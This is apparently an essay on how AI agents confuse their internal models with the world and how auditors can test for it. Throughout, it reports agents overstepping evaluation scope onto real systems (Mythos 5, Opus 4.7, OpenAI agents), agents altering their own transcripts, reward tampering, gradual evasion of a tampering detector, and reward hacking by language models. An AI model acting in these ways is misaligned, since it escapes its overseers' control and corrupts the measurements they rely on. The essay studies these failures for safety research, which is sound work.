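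The harness should write these labels where it can, since a model that invents a tool result can also invent a label for it. But a label written by the model can still help. Sethi and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt, requiring the model to state whether retrieval had succeeded before it answered. The rate of false responses fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. Of 688 responses, 92 improved and one got worse, and the model's statement was correct at least 99.7% of the time. The researchers attribute the drop to the model having an explicit alternative to answering. The standard prompts of the nine agent frameworks they examined include no instructions for what a model should do when a tool fails.

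### Separate channels for imagined and observed content

Engineers can also prevent some mix-ups by controlling which parts of the system can write where. For a language-model agent, the harness can stop the model once it writes a tool request, run the tool itself, and add the result in a field the model can't write to. This would have prevented the early final answers in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*. The tool should also report its failures as failures, given how much difference this made for Sethi and colleagues.

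Filtering the finished text is a weaker substitute. *AgentAM* tested a filter that looked for fake tool calls and for values in the style of the predictive model. The filter blocked only 12% of the answers under the neutral prompt, because an invented number in a plain sentence has neither feature.

In the parcel robot, only the camera software would write to the store of sightings, and the planner would write its imagined results to a separate store. The planner would still read both stores to compare its predictions with what happened. Brains may do something similar. Ortega and colleagues mention the hypothesis that the motor system sends the sensory system a copy of each command, which helps the brain distinguish the effects of a person's own movements from outside events. This might be why people can't tickle themselves.

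A secure channel shows where something came from, but not whether it is true. If someone tapes a photograph over a robot's camera lens, the robot still receives the misleading image through its own camera. In the incidents Anthropic reported, the false statement about internet access was in the evaluation prompt, where a model should expect to find reliable instructions. The models needed to treat the prompt's description of their surroundings as a claim that evidence could overturn.

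### Acting as if the setting is real

When an agent can't tell whether its setting is real, it could act as though it were. Suppose that a risky shortcut saves the robot 1 unit of effort, and would do 100 units of damage in a real building but none in a simulated one. If $t$ is the probability that the building is simulated, the shortcut is worth taking only if

$$1>100(1-t),\quad\text{that is, if } t>0.99$$

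A robot that is 95% sure it is in a simulation should still avoid the shortcut.

The calculation is reliable only if $t$ is accurate, however. Mythos 5 became confident on weak evidence, so a rule that applied only when it was unsure might not have stopped it. A stricter rule would have the agent treat every system as real unless its operators have listed it as part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. The list has to be exact, though, because the fictional target in the Opus 4.7 runs had the same name as a real website, and a list of names would have included the real site.

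The rule has drawbacks, though Anthropic gives no figures for them. Developers test for dangerous abilities to find out the most a model can do. A model that holds back whenever a target might be real will score lower, and its developers may underestimate it. The rule could also lead the robot to call the police about a rehearsed theft, so the cautious choice is an action that would be acceptable whether the theft is real or rehearsed, such as calling its owner.

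An agent that follows the rule behaves in tests as it would in real use, which makes the tests more informative. But an agent that has a bad goal and behaves well only in tests would undermine that goal by following the rule, so its designers couldn't count on it to adopt the rule by choice.

Douglas and colleagues suggest the reverse, limiting a powerful model by leaving it mistaken about what it can affect. The Mythos 5 run is another reason not to use confusion as a safeguard. The model had already recognised that its plan would be wrong in the real world, but went ahead because it believed nothing outside the test could be harmed.

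The rule also doesn't stop an agent that knows a system is real or off limits and continues anyway, as Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's agents did. Such an agent needs a different goal or better training. Until then, its developers have to contain it in ways that don't depend on its beliefs, and check before each test that the network has no route to the outside.

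## Checking a planner's causal model

An auditor who has to approve the parcel robot needs to know what its planner expects to happen if the robot guards the parcel, tapes a photograph over the lens or overwrites the record. The engineers may not be able to tell her, because the robot learned its model from data. Depending on her access, she may only be able to set tasks and watch, or she may also be able to read the system's internal activity or ask it questions. In every case she should first measure how often each action really keeps a parcel in the room, so that she can compare the robot's model with the results.

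### Behaviour only: changing the environment

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that keeps making good decisions when its environment changes must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, gives the intuition that an agent has to know what causes an outcome to control it despite disturbances. To cope with disturbances to those causes, the agent has to know what causes them, and so on back along the causal chain.

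The proof works by changing the environment gradually and noting where the agent's decision flips. Suppose that every evening, before the robot looks, the auditor has it report whether the parcel is in the room. It scores a point for a correct report. She tells it that she has removed the parcel with probability $q$. If the robot thinks that the parcel would otherwise be there with probability $p$, it should report "in the room" as long as

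$$(1-q)\,p>0.5$$

A robot that switches to "gone" at $q=0.375$ therefore has $p=0.5/0.625=0.8$.

She then locks the door, tells the robot, and repeats the test. The robot now switches at $q=0.474$, so its probability with a locked door is 0.95, and its model has an arrow from the door to the parcel. Next she unlocks the door, tapes a photograph over the lens, and tells the robot that too. A robot with the right arrows still switches at 0.375, because a photograph doesn't move a parcel. If the robot has learned only that parcels and images of parcels occur together, it will switch later.

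Richens and Everitt show that, for almost all environments, if an agent decides perfectly under every such change, one can recover from its decisions the whole causal graph of the variables that affect its score, along with their probabilities. If the agent's decisions fall slightly short of the best possible score, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the recovered graph may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to make good decisions under these changes.

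Their theorem covers only decisions that don't change the environment, such as reports. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends it to agents whose actions do change their surroundings, as guarding does. But the reconstruction uses unlimited, exact knowledge of what the agent would decide. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as an open problem how much the reconstruction degrades when an auditor has only samples of those decisions.

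### Behaviour only: offering a choice of goals

If the robot accepts instructions, the auditor can change its goal instead of its environment. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues proved that an agent must contain an accurate predictive model of its environment if it does reasonably well at a wide enough range of goals with many steps. They point out that the similar-sounding "good regulator" theorem (Conant and Ashby, 1970) shows only that the agent's actions follow a fixed rule, which could be to do the same thing in every situation.

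Their proof contains a procedure for reading a probability from an agent's choices. To find out how likely the robot thinks it is that guarding keeps the parcel safe for a night, the auditor would proceed as follows:

1. She picks a number of nights $n$, and two harmless opening moves, say turning left and turning right.
2. She sets the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can turn left, guard on $n$ nights and have the parcel survive on at most $k$ of them. Or it can turn right, guard on $n$ nights and have the parcel survive on more than $k$.
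3. She notes which way it turns, and repeats this with larger values of $k$.
4. She takes the smallest $k$ at which it turns left, $k^*$, and estimates the probability as $(k^*-\tfrac12)/n$.

The robot has to guard the parcel every night under either option, so it can't lower the count by neglecting the parcel. The auditor needs to see only the robot's first move and doesn't have to wait $n$ nights.

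If the robot's model gives guarding a success rate of 0.9, then for ten nights it compares these probabilities:

| $k$ | Survives on at most $k$ nights | Survives on more than $k$ nights | The robot turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.93 | Right |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.74 | Right |
| 9 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Left |

It switches at 9, so the estimate is 0.85. With a hundred nights it would switch at 90, for an estimate of 0.895.

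Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem includes a failure rate $\delta$. The agent must achieve each goal at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent would. For the simpler estimate $\hat p=k^*/n$, Richens and colleagues prove that

$$|\hat p-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n(1-\delta)}}$$

where $p$ is the true probability. With $p=0.9$ and $\delta=0.2$, the error is at most 0.11 for ten nights and 0.034 for a hundred. The bound tolerates very poor agents if their goals are long enough. An agent with $\delta=0.9$ and a hundred nights has the same bound as a perfect agent with ten.

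This guarantee concerns how the world actually works, and it holds only if the robot is competent. An auditor usually wants to know what the robot believes, right or wrong. Richens and colleagues note that the same procedure recovers those beliefs too, if the agent's choices are reasonably consistent with its own model. A robot that wrongly believes the parcel survives 30% of nights whether or not it is guarded would switch at 3. The auditor can see the mistake because she has measured the real rate.

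She can run the same test on all three of the robot's actions, once for nights on which the parcel survives and once for nights on which the evening image shows a parcel. With the predictions from the earlier example, a robot with a correct model switches at these values of $k$ out of ten:

| Action | Parcel in the room | Image shows a parcel |
|---|---|---|
| Guard the parcel | 9 | 9 |
| Tape a photograph over the lens | 3 | 10 |
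| Overwrite the record | 3 | 3 |

If a robot switches at 10 for the parcel after taping, its choices alone don't show what is wrong. It may believe that photographs deter thieves, or it may take the word "parcel" in its instructions to mean a brown shape in the image, which is the pointers problem again. *Math for AI safety* raises the general question of whose latent variables a recovered model uses.

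### How well the procedure works, and who escapes it

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, ten agents for each amount, and reconstructed each agent's model from its choices. The average errors in the recovered probabilities included these:

| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 100 | Up to depth 600 |
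|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 3,000 | 0.097 | 0.060 | 0.058 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Depth is the number of sub-goals in a sequence. Longer goals hardly improve the recovered models of the least experienced agents, presumably because those agents' own models are wrong and the questions recover the wrong model more exactly. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but the recovered models were still fairly accurate. However, all these agents already planned with an explicit learned model, so the experiment shows that the procedure can find a model when an agent has one. The claim that agents without an explicit model must also contain a model depends on the proof.

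The theorem doesn't cover short-sighted agents, which pursue only goals they must achieve with their next action. A short-sighted robot needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely. It should guard whether guarding succeeds 90% of the time and charging 30%, or guarding 51% and charging 50%. If the two rates were equal, either choice would be right, whatever the rate. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect short-sighted agent's choices reveal nothing about the size of any probability. A goal that spans many nights is different, because the robot has to compare how many successes and failures it expects.

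An auditor who only watches an agent pursue one long-term goal, such as the robot guarding its parcel, also learns little about the rest of its model. According to *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026), the best policy for one reward contains $n\log m$ bits of information about an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, while a full description of such an environment can need 1,900 separate probabilities.

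The theorem qualifies Rodney Brooks's view that a robot can do without a model. A robot with a narrow task can, but the behaviour of one that handles many long tasks contains the information for a model, whether or not its designers intended it. *Math for AI safety* cautions that the theorem doesn't show how the agent represents the model internally, or whether it does at all. An agent could also pass a check of its model without representing it as a model.

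### Extensions and criticisms since 2025

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed probabilities, that the agent can get from any state to any other, that it sees the whole state, and that it never chooses at random. The parcel room breaks most of these assumptions. Thieves change their habits, and a stolen parcel may never come back, so the auditor would need a new box for each loss. The most serious violation is that the robot doesn't see the whole state, because it sees the parcel only through a camera that it can cover.

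*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. Even agents that choose at random must learn about their environment, provided their failure rate is below one half, though the estimates are rougher. With a hundred nights and $\delta=0.2$, the bound for guarding rises from 0.034 to about 0.059. The paper also covers agents that see only part of the state, although the goals still refer to the full state, as when an auditor gives the robot a goal about the parcel itself.

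Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, explains the problem with goals that refer only to what the agent can observe. Different hidden situations can produce the same observation, so an agent can do well without revealing which of several hidden mechanisms it expects. Nayebi does prove that the agent needs memory, because doing well requires it to distinguish two histories if they lead to clearly different predictions on the tests. For example, a robot that taped a photograph over its lens this morning sees the same image as one with a clear lens. If the tests include what the camera will show after someone peels off the photograph, the robot has to remember the taping to do well.

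Nayebi also adapts the estimate to agents that choose at random. Let $r_k$ be the probability that the robot opts for "more than $k$". The auditor calculates

$$\hat p=\frac1n\left(\sum_{k=0}^{n} r_k-\frac12\right)$$

For a robot that always switches at 9 out of 10, this again gives 0.85. Nayebi assumes only that the agent does well on average over the tests, which is more realistic, but the guarantee about the agent's model then also holds only on average. An average error of 0.02 over fifty probabilities could mean that forty-nine are exact and the robot is completely wrong about the fiftieth, which might be whether a photograph protects a parcel.

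Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a different criticism of the original condition in *World Models in Pieces*. They prove that if an agent falls short of the optimum and always responds to the same state and goal with the same action, no limit below 1 on its failure rate holds for goals of every length. For example, a robot that succeeds 95% as often as the best possible agent at one task succeeds less than 5% as often at sixty such tasks in a row. They therefore certify one link at a time, using goals that depend on that link alone. The resulting error has one term that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ and another for the agent's failures. Their method needs the true probability as an input, which would be a serious drawback for someone trying to learn how the world works, but the auditor has already measured it. Certifying single links also suits her because she cares far more about the lens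 than about most of the building.

The test with $k$ and $n$ can't establish the direction of causation between things that change together within a single step, such as the parcel's position and the image. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be perfect at every goal without knowing this direction, but must know it to adapt to changes in the environment. The auditor therefore needs the earlier method, with its announced removals and photographs, to check the link between parcel and camera.

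The test also doesn't settle counterfactuals, as Nayebi shows. Suppose a parcel survives 90% of nights with a guard and 30% without, and last night it was stolen while the robot was charging. Those two rates are compatible with any probability between 86% and 100% that guarding would have saved it. An investigator who wants to blame the robot for a loss needs a more detailed model of how thieves behave.

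### With access to internals

Many agents trained by reward contain Q-values, which estimate the total future reward from taking each action in each situation. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) uses these to work out what the agent expects its actions to do. Its method, P-learning, searches for a model of the environment under which the Q-values would be consistent with one another.

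Suppose that after a night of guarding, the parcel will be on the table, on the shelf or gone, and that the robot values the parcel being anywhere in the room at 10 and its absence at 0. If the Q-value of guarding is 9, then

$$10\,P(\text{table})+10\,P(\text{shelf})+0\,P(\text{gone})=9$$

The robot's model therefore gives a 10% chance of losing the parcel, but the equation doesn't show how the other 90% is split between the table and the shelf. If the robot also has Q-values for a goal of keeping the parcel on the table, and guarding has a value of 6 under that goal, the probabilities must be 0.6 for the table, 0.3 for the shelf and 0.1 for loss. In general, an auditor needs at least as many suitable goals as there are states if outcomes are random, and often just one if they are deterministic.

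In experiments, Letcher and colleagues needed fewer goals. They recovered almost perfect models of three versions of a grid with four rooms, each more random than the one before, from agents with 1, 4 and 20 goals. They also trained an agent to move a simulated arm to four positions and extracted its model. They then trained a new policy entirely inside this model, and it was close to optimal at reaching target speeds, which had never been a goal of the original agent. An auditor who looks only at the tasks an agent was trained for could therefore underestimate what its knowledge makes possible. However, the extracted model is only as good as the agent's Q-values, and many systems, including most language models, don't have Q-values.

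For those systems the usual tool is a probe. The classic example is Othello-GPT, from *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained a small network to predict legal next moves in the board game Othello, using lists of moves but no board positions. Probes could still recover from its internal activity which squares were empty, black or white. When the researchers altered that activity so that the probe would show a disc as flipped, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg later found that simpler, linear probes also work if the labels are "mine" and "theirs" rather than "black" and "white", so the original labels had made the representation look more complicated than it was.

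To probe the parcel robot, the auditor first needs recordings in which the image is wrong about whether the parcel is there. If the image is right in 990 of 1,000 recordings, a probe that reads the robot's representation of the image will score 99% as a probe for the parcel, even though it is wrong on all of the other ten. She should therefore remove the parcel while a photograph over the lens still shows it, and test the probe on those recordings separately.

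Richens and colleagues point out that even a successful probe is trained on labelled examples, so it may have learned from them some of the knowledge it seems to find in the planner. A stronger test is to alter the planner's internal activity. If the auditor changes the robot's representation of the parcel to "gone" and leaves the image alone, the planner should send the robot to search. If the plan stays the same, the robot may be planning with something other than that representation.

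Richens and colleagues see a risk of circular reasoning here. To count such a result as proof of a world model, we have to expect the agent to respond sensibly to an altered state, which comes close to assuming that it already has a causal model. This matters less to the auditor, who wants to know whether a particular variable affects the plan. Probes also have an advantage over behavioural tests, since they can find knowledge that a poor planner fails to use. But the auditor may have to retrain them after every update to the robot.

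### Good predictions from an incoherent model

A photograph over the lens makes every image easy to predict, so accurate predictions alone don't show that a robot has a good model.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues proposed two tests that are harder to pass. If two histories lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, it should allow some continuation after one but not the other. For example, the robot's model should make the same predictions whether the courier or the owner put the parcel on the table. If the table holds only a photograph of a parcel, the model should predict a different result when someone tries to lift the box.

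Vafa and his colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The networks nearly always proposed legal turns and could find routes between new pairs of places. But they did badly on the two tests, and the street map that the researchers reconstructed from their output contained streets that don't exist, some passing over others. According to Vafa, closing just 1% of the streets cut the accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. Networks trained on random routes had a much more coherent map than those trained on efficient ones, probably because random routes include turns that efficient routes leave out.

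A 2025 follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, applied a similar idea to physics. Vafa and colleagues trained a network to predict planets' orbits, which it did accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets. The predicted forces didn't follow Newton's law of gravity, and the law that best fitted them changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

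These were small networks trained on one kind of data, so the results don't show that a large language model or a modern robot has the same fault. The tests carry over more easily than the results because they need only the system's predictions, so an auditor can run them without access to its internals. The auditor might also close a corridor the robot normally uses and see whether it finds another way to the parcel.

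### When the system can answer questions

If the robot can answer questions, the auditor could ask it whether the parcel is in the room, but it is difficult to train the robot to answer with what it knows. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault from a thief who could make the cameras show a diamond that is no longer there.

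*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers a separate network, the reporter, that reads the AI's internal activity and answers questions about it. Engineers train the reporter on questions that people have already answered. This training could produce a *direct translator*, which reports what the AI's model represents, or a *human simulator*, which reports what a person looking at the camera images would believe. On an ordinary day, both would answer "in the room" when asked where the parcel is. If the robot has taped over its lens and its model correctly represents the parcel as gone, the translator answers "gone" and the simulator still answers "in the room".

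Ordinary training data doesn't distinguish the translator from the simulator, because people can label only the cases they understand, and in those cases what a person would believe is also true. When the labels contain mistakes, training favours the simulator. Suppose the owner labels 1,000 answers by looking at the camera feed, and a photograph fools her in five cases. The 995 correct labels match both the translator and the simulator, but the five mistaken ones match only the simulator.

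The auditor can improve on this by staging thefts with a photograph and labelling them correctly. A reporter that simulates the fooled owner will then do badly, but one that simulates the auditor, who knows about photographs, will do as well as the translator. It will go wrong only when the robot uses a trick that no auditor has thought of, and nobody can label examples of such tricks.

Christiano and colleagues considered penalising complicated reporters, since simulating a person sounds harder than reading out a fact. They found that this could backfire if the AI's concepts are very different from human ones, because translating them might then be more complicated than simulating a person. They looked for a method that would work in the worst case, and left that problem open.

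Results in easier cases are more encouraging. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues trained language models to give wrong answers whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Probes of the middle layers usually still found the right answer. The best method closed 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful prompts on a standard measure of accuracy, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe. But the models had a simple reason to be wrong, and the researchers knew all the answers. Checking a robot would be much harder if it used a trick its auditor couldn't recognise.

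### Detecting tampered measurements

A narrower problem is to find out whether good measurements came from a good result. Suppose the room has a camera, a pressure plate under the parcel and a sensor that reads a tag on the box. If each wrongly reports a parcel 5% of the time, independently of the others, all three will do so by accident in about one case in 8,000. If someone tampers with all three sensors in 1% of thefts, tampering explains about 99% of the thefts in which every sensor still reports a parcel. Adding sensors therefore protects the auditor well against accidental errors, but not against a robot that can tamper with all of them.

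*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a task for language models. It introduces four text datasets in which each example has several measurements of an outcome. A detector can learn from trusted examples, where nothing has tampered with the measurements. It is then given other examples in which every measurement is positive, and must distinguish those where the outcome really happened from those where something interfered with the measurements. The researchers' methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance.

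Tampering has since become a practical concern, because many of the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident looked for ways to alter their own transcripts. The 2023 results aren't strong enough for an auditor to rely on a detector alone in a case like that. She should keep at least one measurement that the robot can't tamper with, such as opening the room herself on unannounced days.

### Which causal links to check first

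An auditor can't check every link in a large causal model. Four kinds of link matter most for an agent that might confuse its model with the world. The auditor should start with the link from the world to the sensor, because she needs it to interpret the others.

| Link | Behaviour only | With internals | With questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the world to the sensor | Announce a theft: bets on the image should change. Announce a photograph over the lens: bets on the parcel shouldn't | Set the parcel variable to "gone": the predicted image should change | What would the camera show if someone took the parcel? |
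| From the sensor to the belief | Show the same image through a clear lens and a covered one: only the clear one should make the robot surer | Compare the probe for the parcel in the two cases | What is your belief based on? |
| From each action to the parcel, the image and the record | Find the $k$ at which the robot switches for each pair | Extract the probabilities from Q-values, if there are any | What will taping the lens change, and what will it leave alone? |
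| From the belief to anything outside | Announce that someone will overwrite the record while the robot can't move: bets on the parcel shouldn't change | Alter the record and hold the action fixed: the predicted parcel should stay the same | Who can read your record? |

A perfect score rules out that the robot would tape the lens because it mistakenly believes this protects the parcel. The auditor shouldn't read the score as approval of the robot's goal, since a robot whose goal is to make the image show a parcel can also pass every row.

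For the last row, the auditor has to check the building as well as the robot. A belief should affect the outside world only through what the robot does, but a thief who reads the record over the network and an owner who hires a guard based on the forecast both create another route. If such a route exists, a correct model has to include it, and a robot that ignores the record when betting on the parcel is making a mistake. The auditor should therefore find out who can read the record before she runs the test, and have the engineers remove any access that nobody needs.

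## Testing whether an agent draws the distinction

A robot with an accurate causal model may still not treat it as a model, like the chess program that had no way to register the displaced bishop. To find out whether a robot can tell its model from the room, the auditor has to create situations in which the two differ and watch what the robot does. She can use four tests, but an agent can pass any one of them without drawing the distinction, so she also needs to know what else would produce a pass.

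### Changing the world or changing the signal

The most direct test lets the agent score well either by doing the task or by changing the signal that measures it. For the parcel robot, the auditor computes the reward from the camera image, leaves a photograph and some tape within reach, and makes guarding the parcel more work than taping the photograph over the camera. The robot passes if it guards the parcel anyway.

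In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues built small grid games of this kind. In one of them, the agent waters tomatoes by walking over them, and each tomato has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The agent gets a reward for every tomato that looks watered. If it steps into a bucket, all the tomatoes look watered to it, though this waters none of them. A second score, which the agent never sees, counts the tomatoes that really are watered. Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms for a million steps each, and both learned to use the bucket.

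They also raise an objection to their own test. The agent cannot tell whether the bucket is a trick or, say, a switch for a sprinkler, since either would make every tomato look watered at once. An agent that fails may therefore have mistaken the bucket for a good way to water tomatoes. The auditor can make her test fairer by first letting the robot tape up the photograph and take it down in an empty room, so it can learn what the photograph does.

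In Kumar, Uesato and colleagues' *REALab* (2020), the reward itself is an object in the room. The agent moves through a simulated 3D world collecting apples, and the distance between two blocks on the floor stores its reward. It can pick the blocks up and carry them off. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, compared several agents in this world:

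| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average score on the real task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward learner | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Reward learner whose reward is out of reach | 6% | 14.8 |
| Learns from approval of the action it takes | 18% | 13.4 |
| Learns from decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |

The tampering detector had caught every case of tampering by a previously unseen agent. The agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

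The last two agents learn from a supervisor who rates actions (in the experiment, a program played this part). In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy $\pi$ at each step. It carries out one of them and asks the supervisor about the other, $k$. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the honest rating of $k$ in situation $s$, and let $c$ be the amount by which any tampering shifts the rating. The agent learns from $\delta(s,k)+c$, but $c$ depends only on what it did, so on average it doesn't favour any $k$ over another:

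$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]$$

The term $\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)$ is the direction in which training would change the policy to make $k$ more likely. Tampering earns no credit in this scheme, as long as it shifts the ratings of all actions equally. An agent that could persuade its supervisor to rate one particular action more highly would break that assumption.

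This result is good for an engineer but complicates the auditor's job. The agent tampers no more often than one whose reward is out of reach, but nothing in its design represents the difference between apples and blocks. It passes the test because its training never rewarded tampering. If its owner later retrains it on ordinary rewards, the auditor's result no longer applies.

An agent with a secure reward has nothing to gain from the blocks, so the 6% presumably comes from bumping into them. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from a failure to keep the equipment working, and recommend comparing an agent's tampering and task score with a baseline agent's. The auditor could measure a baseline for the robot by counting how often it covers its lens when nothing depends on the image.

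A robot may also pass because it plans too poorly to find a way to cheat. In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) gave simplified versions of AIXI a tile that would set their reward or their observations to the best possible value. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently went to the tile, while weaker planners sometimes missed it. They also describe two forms of belief tampering, in which an agent edits a stored belief or rewrites the program that updates its beliefs, but their simulations covered only rewards and observations. The auditor should repeat the test whenever the engineers improve the robot's planner.

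### Language-model agents that can reach their own score

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, reran the gridworlds with four language models as the agents. In the tomato game, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 on the visible reward and 3.4 on the hidden one. Qwen3-235B-Instruct averaged 5.0 on both, so it apparently didn't use the bucket, though it also watered few tomatoes. Training smaller models on the visible reward widened the gap between the scores. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to the models already knowing how to collect some reward, which led them to stop exploring before they found the safer policy.

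In the same study, one model also passed a test for the wrong reason. In a game that tests whether an agent lets people switch it off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a nearly perfect hidden score, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the off switch for an item to collect. It walked into the switch and then concluded that the item "must have been picked up".

These results are weaker evidence about the map-territory distinction than they may seem, because the prompts didn't tell the models what the task was. A model that hasn't been told to water tomatoes can hardly be said to choose the appearance of watered tomatoes over the real thing. In another game, a boat race, telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, out of about 45. The missing instructions therefore explain much of the shortfall, but not the remaining 23 points or so.

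The boat race doesn't test whether an agent draws the distinction, because the agent sees the track correctly the whole time and exploits a loophole that lets it collect reward by moving back and forth over one square. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) makes a similar separation between wireheading and other reward hacking, because the remedies differ. A designer can close a loophole like the one in the boat race by writing a better reward, but an agent that controls the measurement, such as a language model that grades its own answers and learns from the grades, can get the maximum from any reward.

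The strongest agents can look for ways to access the scoring process without being prompted, as OpenAI's did when they tried to alter their transcripts during the Hugging Face incident. Such an agent may pass only because it suspects a test. Even an agent that doesn't suspect one can pass by chance. A robot that tampers in 3% of trials would still guard the parcel in all of 100 trials about 5% of the time. Leike and colleagues point out that a set of tests can reveal a problem but can't prove that there isn't one.

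### Telling belief from fact

Developmental psychologists have two well-known tests for whether a child understands that a representation can differ from what it represents. In a false-belief task, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The psychologist asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. Most three-year-olds point to the box, where the marble is, and most five-year-olds point to the basket, where Sally thinks it is. *CogToM* (2026), a collection of such tasks for language models, also includes versions about what a container holds. In an appearance-reality task, the child handles a sponge painted to look like a rock and then says what it looks like and what it really is. Young children tend to give the same answer to both questions.

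The auditor can use the photograph to give the parcel robot an appearance-reality task. The auditor takes the parcel away, tapes up the photograph in front of the robot, and asks what the camera shows and what is on the table. The robot should answer "a parcel" and "nothing". If it answers "a parcel" twice, it is treating what the camera shows as what is on the table.

Language models have improved quickly at false-belief tasks. Kosinski (2024) wrote 40 of these tasks for *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* and counted a task as solved only if a model got all eight versions right. ChatGPT-3.5 solved 20% and GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds. Small models do much worse. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) found that only 34% of 41 open-weight models were sensitive to what a character in the story knew.

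A stricter measure counts a success only if the model answers every variant of a question correctly. According to the LessWrong post *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, the best score in 2023 was GPT-4's 12.3. GPT-5.5 now scores 67.4, and Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all score above 60. People score 87.5 and do about equally well on every variant. The models' scores drop most when they have to list everyone who knows a fact, which suggests that they often answer the simpler questions correctly without a complete account of who knows what.

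Models show a different weakness when the user holds the false belief. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2025), in *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, tested 24 models on 13,000 questions. In one task, the user says "I believe that X" and then asks whether they believe X. The correct answer is yes, whether or not X is true. GPT-4o was right 98.2% of the time when the claim was true and 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90% to 14.4%. According to Nature Asia's press release (2025), models released since GPT-4o were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, and older models were 38.6% less likely.

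The same models did far better with other people's beliefs. When the sentence was about Mary instead of the user, the newer models lost only 1.6% in accuracy on false beliefs. They therefore seem able to represent a false belief as a belief. When the belief was the user's, they corrected the claim instead of answering the question.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested this explanation on ten newer open-weight models. They asked the question with 18 different expressions and measured how much accuracy fell when the claim was false. The drop was 28 percentage points for "I believe" and 50 for "I vaguely remember". With "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher on false claims. In a sample of the models' written reasoning, the models checked whether the claim was true in 43% of answers. On false claims, they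 were right 25% of the time when they checked and 76% when they didn't.

They then added an instruction about fact-checking to the prompt. Averaged over four ordinary expressions of belief, such as "I think" and "I suppose", the accuracy on false claims changed as follows:

| Instruction | Accuracy on false claims |
|---|---|
| None | 48.3% |
| The model must check the claim | 37.2% |
| The model may check the claim | 56.8% |
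| The model must not check the claim | 80.7% |

One sentence of instruction removes most of the failure, so Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models can do the task but confuse it with another one. Their conclusion seems right for the models they tested, which didn't include the strongest commercial ones. An auditor therefore shouldn't infer from such a failure that a model lacks the distinction, but should rephrase the question to make clear that it is about the belief. A model that draws the distinction only after a reminder is still a risk, because nobody will remind it when it works alone.

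### What a correct answer about beliefs shows

If a story in a false-belief task mentions only one colour, a model can pass by repeating it. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot in language models*, found that a model with 3 billion parameters scored 94% on items like this. When the story gave one colour as the belief and another as the fact, it scored 28%, well below the 50% expected from picking one of the two at random. A model could also pass by repeating the last colour, so they shuffled the sentences too, and models with 7 billion parameters still passed.

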